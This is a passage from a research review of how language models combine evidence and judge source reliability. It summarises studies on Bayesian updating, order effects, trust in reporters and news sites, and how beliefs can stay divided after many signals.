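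Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability on all but one or two of the problems, even at a low reasoning setting. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) has a similar result for coloured chips drawn from urns. Nine of its ten model configurations combined the evidence correctly, apart from rounding, when told what the urns contained.

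The smaller models did worse. Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. The weights here are in units of one independent report:

| Dependence | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku 5.5's weight | Haiku's ÷ correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 2.91 |

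GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake. Its answers moved only 0.28 times as far as they should have on the log-odds scale, which is a c of 0.28 in Benjamin's formula. More than half of its answers repeated the starting probability from the prompt.

This isn't a clean comparison between large and small models, because Haiku and Luna had their reasoning modes turned off. Haiku could still write some working before its answer. In a later run, Shao and colleagues told the models not to show any reasoning. Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens (words or parts of words) to 15, and the number of its answers within 0.001 of the correct one fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The two runs differed in date as well as prompt, but the result is consistent with what happened in ProteinWorld.

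Even the best models became less exact when the prompt described the dependence between reports in words instead of numbers. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both matched the original answer on all 998 problems when given the numbers, but with the verbal description Opus came within 0.001 of it on 319 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 435. This is partly unavoidable, since a verbal description doesn't determine a single correct number. Opus was still fairly close. At a dependence of 0.3, it counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 independent ones, when the true figure was 1.70.

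Models have improved quickly at this kind of problem. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) gave three OpenAI models a classic experiment in which people judge which of two cages a set of balls came from. GPT-3.5 did worse than people, GPT-4 did about as well, and GPT-4o did better. On a sample of 100 trials, the models were right 63%, 85% and 94% of the time, respectively. The researchers also replaced the cages and balls with ponds and fish to test whether the models would show different habits in a more familiar setting. The change made no significant difference for any of them.

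A language model can weigh advice unevenly even when it knows how accurate the advice is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model answered a question and then received advice of known accuracy. Advice that contradicted its answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while advice that agreed moved it 1.10 times as much. If the model had applied one default strength to all advice, the error would have been the same in both cases. The model seems to have reacted to being contradicted, which is a different error from misjudging the advice's accuracy.

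### Updates in base models

The models discussed so far have all been through post-training. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models, which have had only pretraining. The models were from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had up to about 15 billion parameters.

Base models continue text, so the researchers inferred the models' beliefs from the probabilities of different continuations. In one example, "My favourite author is" can continue with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is an earlier sentence, "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers calculated a likelihood ratio from the probability the model assigned to that sentence after each author's name. They then measured how much the sentence changed the model's odds between the two authors. As in 20 Questions,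 this tests whether a model is consistent with its own judgments, regardless of how good those judgments are.

Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and actual changes in log-odds over 6,460 cases. It was higher in larger models, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. That number describes how closely coherence follows size, and the coherence of the models themselves was considerably lower:

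| Model | Parameters | Coherence | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 10 billion | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Because coherence is a correlation, a model that halved every update would still score a perfect 1, even though it would underreact to all evidence. The slope of the updates is a better measure of their size, and it would be 1 for a Bayesian. Every model had a slope below 0.5. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 3 on average.

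The low slopes could mean that pretraining leaves models with a default that is too weak, but there are other explanations. Random error in the measured likelihood ratios would make the slope too low even in a model that updates correctly. Imran and colleagues also found lower slopes when the evidence was an improbable piece of text. This resembles the rarity effect that Noor and Yang's theory of partial trust predicts in people, but it may just be a side effect of measuring beliefs with the probabilities of phrases.

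### From beliefs to predictions and choices

A model can draw the right conclusion from evidence and then fail to use that conclusion. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *BayesBench* with three sizes of Llama 3 and four of Qwen 2.5, all older models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In one of their tasks, the model sees a user's ratings of up to 50 films and has to work out which of four types the user belongs to. It also has to predict the user's rating of another film. The correct prediction combines the two:

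> probability of a rating = sum over types of (probability of the type) × (probability of the rating for that type)

Suppose one type of user gives a film five stars 80% of the time, and the only other type does so 20% of the time. If a model is 90% sure that a user is the first type, it should predict five stars with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

Larger models identified the user's type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. Asking them to assume the most likely type when predicting sometimes helped. The models had less information than the Bayesian calculation, because they were given only the average rating that each type gives a film, while the calculation used the full spread of ratings. That could explain why their predictions were imperfect, but it less easily explains why identifying the type more accurately didn't reliably improve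 them.

Models also updated by the wrong amount in a simpler task with biased coins. Smaller models kept their predictions too close to 50%. Larger models distinguished better between the coins, but often moved their predictions too far towards 0% or 100%.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game to separate mistakes in interpreting evidence from mistakes in choosing what evidence to collect. The player has four buttons that flash red or green. One flashes red 90% of the time, and the others flash red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the biased one.

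Each red flash multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A green flash divides them by 5, so it is much stronger evidence. A button that has flashed red five times and green twice is therefore slightly less likely to be the biased one than a button that nobody has pressed. Someone who treated the two colours as equally strong evidence would favour the first button.

The best strategy, always pressing the available button most likely to be biased, wins 67.8% of games. The researchers split the gap between this win rate and each player's into two parts. Inference loss is how much more often the player would have won by naming the most likely button given the flashes they saw. Sampling loss is the rest, which comes from pressing less informative buttons.

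The 46 people who completed all 100 games won about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. For the eight models that played both with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average but sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning interpreted the evidence as well as people or better. But every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one of the 36 conditions.

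GPT-5 did better in 15-round games when it used extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, the buttons it pressed were hardly more likely to be biased than buttons picked at random, and the button it finally named had a 52% chance of being the right one. With extended reasoning, the buttons it pressed had a 61% chance of being biased, and the button it named had an 80% chance of being right.

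This task can't detect whether a player doubles or halves the strength of all the evidence, because that player would still rank the buttons correctly and lose nothing. Losses come from misjudging how strong one observation is relative to another, from forgetting, and from careless choices.

### Why the order of the evidence shouldn't matter

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of memory to the choices, in which each piece of evidence counts for more or less depending on when it arrived. For a forgetful player, the weight of a piece of evidence is

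> weight = e^(−β × number of rounds since it arrived)

If β is 0, the player remembers everything perfectly. If β is 0.1, evidence from ten rounds ago has 37% of its original weight. A negative β selects a different formula in which the earliest evidence counts most. The fits suggest that extended reasoning makes models accumulate evidence in a more human-like way.

When pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, a Bayesian multiplies their likelihood ratios. The product is the same in any order, so any weighting by position conflicts with Bayes' rule. Statisticians call a sequence *exchangeable* if every ordering of it is equally probable. Someone who believes a sequence is exchangeable should end with the same belief whatever order it comes in.

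Suppose a model starts at even odds and sees strong evidence for a hypothesis, with a ratio of 10, and weak evidence against it, with a ratio of 2. The correct odds are 5, a belief of 83%. If the model gives the earlier piece only half its weight on the log scale, its belief depends on the order:

| Order | Odds | Belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong evidence first | √10 / 2 = 1.6 | 61% |
| Weak evidence first | 10 / √2 = 7.1 | 88% |

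A wrong default strength doesn't cause this order effect. An agent that treats every signal as having a ratio of 2 reaches the same wrong belief whatever order the signals come in. A prior over hypotheses can't explain the difference between 61% and 88% either. So order effects are evidence that a model isn't following Bayes' rule, even from mistaken assumptions, unless it had reason to think the order was informative.

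Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models in this way to see whether in-context learning is Bayesian. Filbry and colleagues cite their paper as finding violations of exchangeability. They also cite Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), who found that models weight examples by their position in the prompt, and Chlon and colleagues (2026), who argue that models are Bayesian only on average over different orderings.

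A model's estimates can depend on how evidence is presented as well as on its order. When Samanta and colleagues showed models the same coin flips either all at once or one at a time in a conversation, the smaller models' estimates differed visibly between the two formats. The gap shrank in larger models.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also found order effects when models acted as jurors and heard evidence in stages. Both large and small models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and they still violated Bayes' rule when told to follow it. The paper attributes this to a primacy bias, meaning that models discount later evidence that conflicts with their initial beliefs. But a sharp fall after weak evidence looks more like giving the latest evidence too much weight.

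### The human curve in language models

Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Nobody seems to have tested a current language model for this whole pattern, which would require showing the model single signals of many different precisions and measuring how far its belief moved after each.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) sounds closest to this topic. The study tested 12 models from the GPT-4 era on 16 classic questions about human biases. Ten were about beliefs, including one about base-rate neglect. Larger and newer models usually answered these ten more rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly right on all of them. The questions show whether a model makes a particular mistake, but they don't vary a signal's precision from weak to strong.

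Bini and colleagues also asked some of the models to forecast a fluctuating series, and these results are more relevant to defaults. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if shocks lasted longer than they did. People made the same mistake in Bastianello and Imas's experiments. The larger models forecast as if shocks lasted about as long as they actually did.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, mostly without reasoning, and found that the models responded to the sign of an evidence score but not to its size. The questions ask whether an action is wise, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. The score measures how much closer the action brings the room to its normal state, from −3 to +3. The result isn't evidence of a fixed default strength, because the score isn't a likelihood ratio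 and the models never stated a degree of belief.

The correct answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero, so a perfect model would also respond only to the sign, saying "yes" just as often at +1 as at +3. Dong and colleagues did find mistakes in where models set the threshold for "yes". Models accepted actions that left things no better about as often as helpful ones, and the typical model approved of helpful actions only about half the time.

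Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, come closer to finding a default strength. They had Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, play poker and state what cards its opponent might hold, then compared its 1,084 answers with Bayesian calculations. The model changed its beliefs by a nearly fixed amount regardless of how much the opponent's actions revealed, much like the agent that treats every signal as having a ratio of 2. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct ones was only about 0.06. However, a poker player has to work out the strength of each clue from the opponent's strategy, so the model may have failed at that step and used a typical update instead. It also neglected base rates, giving bad hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%.

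The results for Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna cover a small part of the curve. Three agreeing reports should have had a strength between 0.62 and 1.86, depending on how closely they were related. This range is just above the point where people switch from overreacting to underreacting to a single signal. Haiku overreacted throughout the range, proportionally more when the evidence was weaker. Luna underreacted at both intermediate levels, proportionally more when the evidence was stronger. Both models therefore adjusted too little to differences in strength, as people do, but neither switched between overreacting and underreacting. The overlap between reports also varied across the problems, while each report's precision stayed at 65%, so the problems test double counting as much as sensitivity to strength. People often double-count related reports too.

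If a prompt stated the precision of each signal, the best current models would probably just calculate the answer, and there would be no curve to find. A more informative test would describe the evidence in ordinary language. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) did something similar, comparing people with eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 210 everyday inferences, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual given that there was an accident on the highway. The models agreed fairly well with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they gave answers near the middle of the scale much less often than people did. These questions have no correct answer, so the models weren't necessarily overreacting. But the results do suggest that models which calculate almost perfectly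 with stated probabilities can still differ from people when they have to supply the probabilities themselves.

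## How language models weigh sources of unknown reliability

A prompt might include a figure from a website or a claim from a colleague but no information about the source's reliability, which is the probability that its report is correct. A language model then has to assume a value, and its answers can reveal what it assumes by default.

### A reporter who is right 80% of the time

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* measures this assumption with two urns, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The prompt tells the model what both urns contain and shows it one chip from one of them. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. These reports are correct 80% of the time, but the prompt omits this figure. The model gives an estimate of the reporter's reliability, a two- or three-sentence explanation of that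 estimate, and a final probability for the urn.

The final probability shows which reliability the model actually used. Suppose that 70% of the chips in the red urn are red and 30% of those in the blue urn are, and that the reporter is right with probability q. The reporter can say "red" after drawing a red chip and telling the truth, or after drawing a blue chip and misreporting it:

> chance of a "red" report from the red urn = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)
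>
> chance of a "red" report from the blue urn = 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the model starts at even odds, its new belief in the red urn should be 0.3 + 0.4q, where q is the source's reliability, so a belief of 62% implies a reliability of 80%.

| Assumed reliability | Likelihood ratio of a "red" report | New belief in the red urn |
| --- | --- | --- |
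| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.63 | 62% |
| 90% | 1.94 | 66% |
| 100% | 2.33 | 70% |

The researchers ran 6,600 sessions with ten configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The models' final beliefs generally matched the stated reliability, but Claude Haiku 4.5's were clearly off in a fifth of its sessions.

The stated values varied a lot. The last column here covers only reporters whom the prompt described as Black or white:

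| Model (low effort, except Haiku) | Exactly 50% | Exactly 100% | In between | Average of answers above 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31% | 6% | 63% | 81–84% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39% | 59% | 2% | 99–100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 1% | 27% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 1% | 92% | 77–79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 7% | 93% | 89–92% |

(A sixth model, Claude Fable 5.1, refused to answer in 54% of sessions.)

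The models either ignored a report completely or trusted it quite a lot. Almost no answers fell between 50% and 60%, as some would have if trust had fallen gradually to 50% from one reporter to the next. Averages can hide this split. Terra's trust in these reporters averaged about 79%, which is almost exactly right, but it hardly ever gave an answer near 80%.

The models most often explained their answers by saying that they had no track record for the reporter. Several wrongly concluded from this that the report was worthless. With a single report, only the average reliability the model expects matters. If half of all reporters always tell the truth and the other half guess, the average is 75%. An answer of 50% makes sense only if the model expects reporters to be wrong as often as they are right. Opus 5 also mentioned the missing track record in one session, but it gave that reporter 90%.

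Every reporter added the same caveat, "I'm not sure how much that tells us, though". The caveat is some reason to be cautious about the reports, but it can't explain why a model trusted some reporters more than others.

### What changes the assumed reliability

Whether a model ignored a report depended mainly on how the prompt described the reporter. The contents of the urns, the colours of the chips and the other features of the task explained only 1.7% of the variation. Models ignored reports more often when the prompt said the participant was left-handed, was tall or had arrived late than when it gave no description.

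Race had the largest effect in GPT-5.6 Luna. At high reasoning effort, it ignored 46% of reports from people described as Black and 9% of those from people described as white. When it did use a report, it trusted Black reporters slightly more than white ones. The researchers think training against racial bias taught the model to discard the report along with the description of the reporter. They call this invisibilization. Opus 5 never ignored a reporter, and Terra ignored white reporters slightly more often than Black ones.

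Instructions could also greatly change the assumed reliability. Adding "Their reports are not always accurate", which should lower a reader's trust a little, raised the share of Black reporters Luna ignored from 34% to 72%, and the share of white reporters from 13% to 37%. When Luna still used a report, its trust fell only from 83% to 77%. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant made it ignore between 63% and 93% of the reports from each group.

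Luna also switched to 50% in nearly every session when the prompt said that it would score the stated reliability but never revealed whether the reports were true. Haiku did the opposite and ignored far fewer reports. (When the models could see after each round whether the reporter had been right, most of them settled close to 80%.)

### Something learned and something someone said

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested a much vaguer source. The model reads a description of a scene and gives the probability that a statement about it is true. In a separate conversation, it gets one more sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. The prompt introduces that sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang planned 23,400 trials with 15 configurations, from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

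When the prompt presented the sentence as something learned, the sentence moved the probability in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Introducing it with "Someone said that" instead reduced this shift by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations, a loss of between about a tenth and just over a third. In GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, the shift fell from 25.3 points to 19.9. The other two configurations, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear difference.

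Human annotators recorded only which way each sentence should move the probability, not how far, so these data can't show whether the models changed their estimates too much or too little. There is also no correct discount for claims introduced with "someone said".

But the data do give some reason to doubt that models apply a single reliability to everything "someone" says. That should reduce the effect of sentences that support a statement and of sentences that count against it. In some models, only one of the two fell much:

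| Model | Supporting sentence: learned | Supporting: someone said | Opposing sentence: learned | Opposing: someone said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |

Jhang noticed this pattern afterwards and didn't test it formally. Some of it could also come from the starting probabilities, since a 10-point change takes more evidence near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

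Reported sentences also caused more moves in the wrong direction in all seven configurations for which Jhang gives the comparison. In Sonnet 5.5, the share rose from 7.9% to 12.5%. Lower trust alone shouldn't cause this unless the model treats the speaker as wrong more often than right. Some of the increase is probably noise, because the models' answers varied when Jhang repeated a question, and noise can reverse a small move more easily than a large one.

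Noise can't easily explain the largest reversals. One scene showed two college football players, and the extra sentence claimed that the players were all ten years old. A version of Gemma 4 lowered its probability for the statement it was judging from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented the claim as something learned, but raised it to 100% when the prompt said "someone said" it. In the second case, the model seems to have rejected the claim because it contradicted the scene, though that doesn't explain why its confidence rose.

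Jhang also found that asking for five weighted estimates of the probability instead of one cut OLMo's average movement from 20.0 points to 6.3, but made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.5. At least in small models, a small movement can therefore result from the form of the question and doesn't necessarily mean that the model trusts its source less.

### Well-known sources and repeated claims

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use whatever information they have about the reliability of real news sites. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in 1973. They then told the model that a particular site gave an answer, which ranged from a third of the true value to three times it, and asked again. The experiment covered 132 news sites and nearly 670,000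 trials.

The size of the models' updates correlated at 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability, measured by combining existing ratings. Both correlations are tiny, so they don't show that popularity matters twice as much. They are also hard to interpret because they pool questions whose answers differ greatly in size.

A fairer comparison changes only the site, keeping the question and the size of the claim's error the same. The models shifted their answers more for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of these comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Larger and newer models did no better, although the newest tested was GPT-5, which is well behind current models.

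Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before updating, the ratings correlated with the sites' actual reliability at 0.41, so the models could partly tell which sites were reliable. Their updates then correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, but with actual reliability at only 0.09, which suggests that they partly followed their ratings once they had written them down.

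A model might also suspect that the user misquoted the site. The researchers checked this with two models by presenting the claim as verified or as a web search snippet, and found similar results.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found much clearer preferences when two sources contradicted each other. They gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, building or event, and asked which fact was correct. The sources were also fictional, so the models could judge them only by type. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the sources' names.

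Models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. As in the experiment with real news sites, models favoured more popular sources, in this case newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

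Repetition was enough to overturn these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media users and varied how the prompt presented the users' claim:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference | Preferred source afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two users' identical tables, shown separately | 34 points | Social media |
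| One table, with both users named above it | 6 points | Government |

If users make their claims independently, a second user adds evidence that a second copy of the first user's table does not. But repeating the table affected the models nearly as much as adding a second user with a separate table, while naming a second user above the same table had little effect.

Haiku 5.5 also overcounted copied reports in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. The best models in that experiment didn't, but the prompt specified how closely the reports depended on each other. Schuster and colleagues also required an immediate answer, so the models they tested couldn't work through the problem first.

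Language models don't always favor the sources they call more credible. Schuster and colleagues tested 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, asking the model directly which source was more credible. In 38 of them, the model's stated preference was significantly opposite to the one it had shown when choosing between facts.

### How much evidence a belief rests on

A source can also affect how much later evidence changes a model's estimate. Suppose two people both put a coin's chance of heads at 50%, one after seeing 2 tosses and the other after seeing 40. Another toss should change the first person's estimate much more than the second's.

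Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the *content* of a belief and the number of observations it is worth its *weight*. To measure the weight, they give a model information about a coin, add 16 new tosses and see how much each affects the final estimate:

> weight = number of new tosses × (effect of the old information / effect of the new tosses)

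The effect of either source, the old information or the new tosses, is how much the final estimate changes per unit change in the share of heads that source indicates. For a Bayesian who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, the old tosses have four times the effect of the new ones, so the weight is 16 × 4, or 64. Because the weight depends on the ratio of the two effects, a low value could mean that the model relies too little on the old information or too much on the new tosses.

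Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 tosses either as a full sequence or as a summary of the counts. Both formats provide the same evidence. When the models answered without reasoning, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses as a sequence and 9 to 151 as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest did.

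The researchers also compared cases where a model's estimates after a sequence and after a summary were within two percentage points of each other. In four of six models, 16 new tosses then moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the sequence. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after the sequence. The sixth model responded similarly in both cases. A user who saw only the first estimate could not detect these differences.

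Even a line break could change how strongly Llama-3.1-8B responded to new tosses. Its prediction of the next toss shifted nearly twice as much as it should have when the new tosses came on a separate line, but not at all when they continued the original line.

### Sources that are right 95% or 55% of the time

Li and colleagues also had a source state the coin's chance of heads. Each prompt gave the accuracy of the source's earlier reports as either 95% or 55%. One reasonable approach is to treat this figure as the probability that the source is right, and to assume that otherwise it knows nothing about the coin. If the source puts the chance of heads at 75%, the right estimate is then 74% for the reliable source and 64% for the unreliable one. If only four of the next 16 tosses are heads, both estimates should fall to about 28%, because the source was almost certainly wrong.

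A model should therefore discount an unreliable source from the start, and stop relying on either source when the tosses clearly contradict it. The first two columns of numbers below show how closely the estimate initially followed the source, where 1 means completely. Under the assumption above, these values should be 0.95 and 0.55. The last two columns show how much of the source's influence remained after the new tosses.

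| Model | Followed 95% source | Followed 55% source | Kept from 95% source | Kept from 55% source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 | 0.74 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

Gemma-3-27B initially believed both sources completely, but it gave up more of the unreliable source's claim when new tosses arrived. The difference in reliability therefore affected how firmly it held each claim, which its first estimates alone would not show. Qwen3-32B was the only one of the six models tested this way that both discounted the unreliable source and dropped that source's claim under contrary evidence, but it still trusted the source too much at first.

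The weight of a source's claim also depended on the question. Li and colleagues asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability that the next toss would be heads. The answers should be the same number, but the claim's weight in tosses was very different:

| Model | Expected heads in 100 tosses | Probability of heads next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not revised | 54 |
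| Qwen3-8B | 288 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 205 | 23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 95 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 4.2 |

Li and colleagues think the models reread the prompt each time and extract whatever evidence the question makes relevant, rather than keeping a running count. Results from tests with reasoning support this explanation. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones, and gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses appeared as a summary or a sequence. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also came close to 64 with both forms, while GPT-6 Sol still gave the summary less weight than the sequence.

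The researchers also changed a model's belief without giving it any evidence. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity, to make it answer as if it had seen more heads or more tails. In Llama-3.1-8B, 16 new, real tosses removed at least 88% of the vector's effect, but only 58% of the effect of an earlier sequence of real tosses. A passage about a library, roughly as long as the new tosses, didn't weaken the vector's effect.

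### One default or several

A model with one default reliability would trust every source equally unless the prompt gave it a reason not to. Opus 5 came closest to this in the urn task. Most of the other results suggest that models have several defaults and that the prompt's wording helps determine which one they use.

A sensible reader would start with different assumptions about different sources. A civil registry, for example, is probably more reliable than an anonymous account. The problem is that the models' trust also depends on things that have no bearing on accuracy, such as whether a reporter is left-handed or which of two equivalent questions the user asks.

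Trust can also depend on the combination of source and claim. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models meaningless statements in New Age language and attributed them to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. The models answered both as themselves and in the role of a survey participant, which made 12 comparisons. In ten of them, the models found the spiritual leader more credible, whereas people had found the scientist more credible. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, they were just as meaningless, but the models found the scientist more credible in ten of the 12 comparisons. A fixed ranking of the two sources could not produce this reversal, but Guan used only two statements of each kind, so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

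Bastianello and Imas's theory that people take their defaults from similar past cases could explain such results. A language model might likewise assume a different level of reliability when a prompt resembles a physics lecture than when it resembles gossip. But these experiments don't show which training data produced the assumptions. Nearly all the models had also been through post-training, which may be where Luna learned to ignore reports from people described by race.

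The results on reasoning suggest that using the evidence in a prompt and judging a source whose reliability isn't given are separate problems. In the coin task, reasoning helped models correctly use the counts in the prompt. In the urn task, the prompt gave models no way to calculate the reporter's reliability. More reasoning raised the share of reports that Sonnet 5 ignored from 8% to 23%, and nearly doubled the gap between Luna's treatment of Black and white reporters.

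## When examples in the context correct a default and when they cannot

A prompt can correct a model's assumption about a source only if it contains evidence about that source. In most of the urn tasks, the prompt contained a single report from a stranger, which gave the model nothing to learn about the source from. Even a thousand reports can leave an agent's default assumption unchanged.

### What a source's reports reveal about it

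Suppose an agent initially gives a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true and repeatedly asks a source about it. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the source is right 80% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is right only 20% of the time. Errors are independent from one report to the next.

The first three reports all support the hypothesis. Either kind of source could have produced them:

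> chance of three supporting reports if the hypothesis is true = 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.462
>
> chance of three supporting reports if it is false = 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.058

The likelihood ratio is 7.9, so the agent's belief in the hypothesis rises to 89%. A thousand more reports would barely change it. Suppose four in five of them support the hypothesis. The agent expects that split from a good source if the hypothesis is true, and from a backwards source if it is false. The reports fit both explanations equally well, so the agent keeps its starting odds of 9 to 1 between them, and its belief settles at 90%. An agent that began with only 10% trust in the source would settle at 10% after the same reports.

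Checking the source's other answers helps the agent tell whether the source is good or backwards. Suppose the agent looks up the correct answers to ten other questions and finds that the source got eight right. A good source is 4⁸/4² = 4,096 times as likely as a backwards one to have that record.

| Evidence | Belief, starting with 90% trust | Belief, starting with 10% trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
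| Three supporting reports | 89% | 11% |
| A thousand reports, 800 supporting | 90% | 10% |
| The thousand reports, plus eight right out of ten checked | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The agent's starting belief in the hypothesis also affects where it settles. If that belief had been 20% instead of 50%, the agent with 90% trust would have settled at 69%, and its trust in the source would have fallen to 69% too. The two beliefs have to match because, after that many reports, the hypothesis is true if and only if the source is good.

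If many independent, unchecked reports on one question split 80–20, the source is either right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time. An agent that already knew the source was right more often than not could infer both the source's reliability and the answer from the split. Such reports can therefore correct an assumption about the strength of the evidence, but not one about its direction (whether the source is usually right or usually wrong).

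An agent that never corrects its assumption about the strength of evidence will usually still reach the truth eventually. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, note that beliefs still converge on the truth if the agent is right about which way each piece of evidence points and the pieces are independent. Before then, the agent can be badly overconfident. Suppose it assumes that a source is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 60%. After 20 reports with a typical 12 right, it gives the truth a probability of 99.6% when it should give 84%. About 6% of the time, no more than eight of the 20 reports are right, and the agent gives the truth a probability of 0.4% or less. With 200 reports, the chance of an error that bad falls to about one in a thousand.

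Real sources seldom give 200 independent reports on one question. More often, they give one report on each of many questions. Without the correct answers, such reports from a single source can't show how reliable it is. If half of the claims it judges are true, it will support about half of them whether it is usually right, no better than chance, or usually wrong.

### How a small doubt can last forever

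Two possible kinds of source make for a crude example. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study the general case, in which people give some probability to every frequency of signals under each hypothesis. After enough signals, everybody knows the long-run frequency. What remains is

> final odds of A over B = starting odds × (density of that frequency under A / density under B)

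The densities describe what each person expected before seeing any signals, so more signals can't change them. Two people with different expectations can keep disagreeing even if they see the same endless sequence of signals.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a tiny doubt about the signals can leave two people with a large disagreement. Suppose one person expects signals to be right almost exactly 80% of the time, another expects almost exactly 79%, and both give a minute probability to the signals being meaningless. If 80% of the signals favour A, the first person becomes sure of A. For the second person, 80% is outside the narrow range that informative signals should produce, so the signals look meaningless and that person's belief returns to where it started. If the two initially gave A probabilities of one third and two thirds, their final beliefs will differ by at least a third, whatever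 share of the signals favours A.

The theorem shows that lasting disagreement can happen, but not how often it does. If the probability each person assigns to unexpected frequencies falls off quickly, as in a bell curve, lasting disagreement disappears as the doubt shrinks, but with heavier tails it remains. Even then, the two people's beliefs come close together for a long stretch before moving apart, so anyone with a realistic amount of data might never see them diverge.

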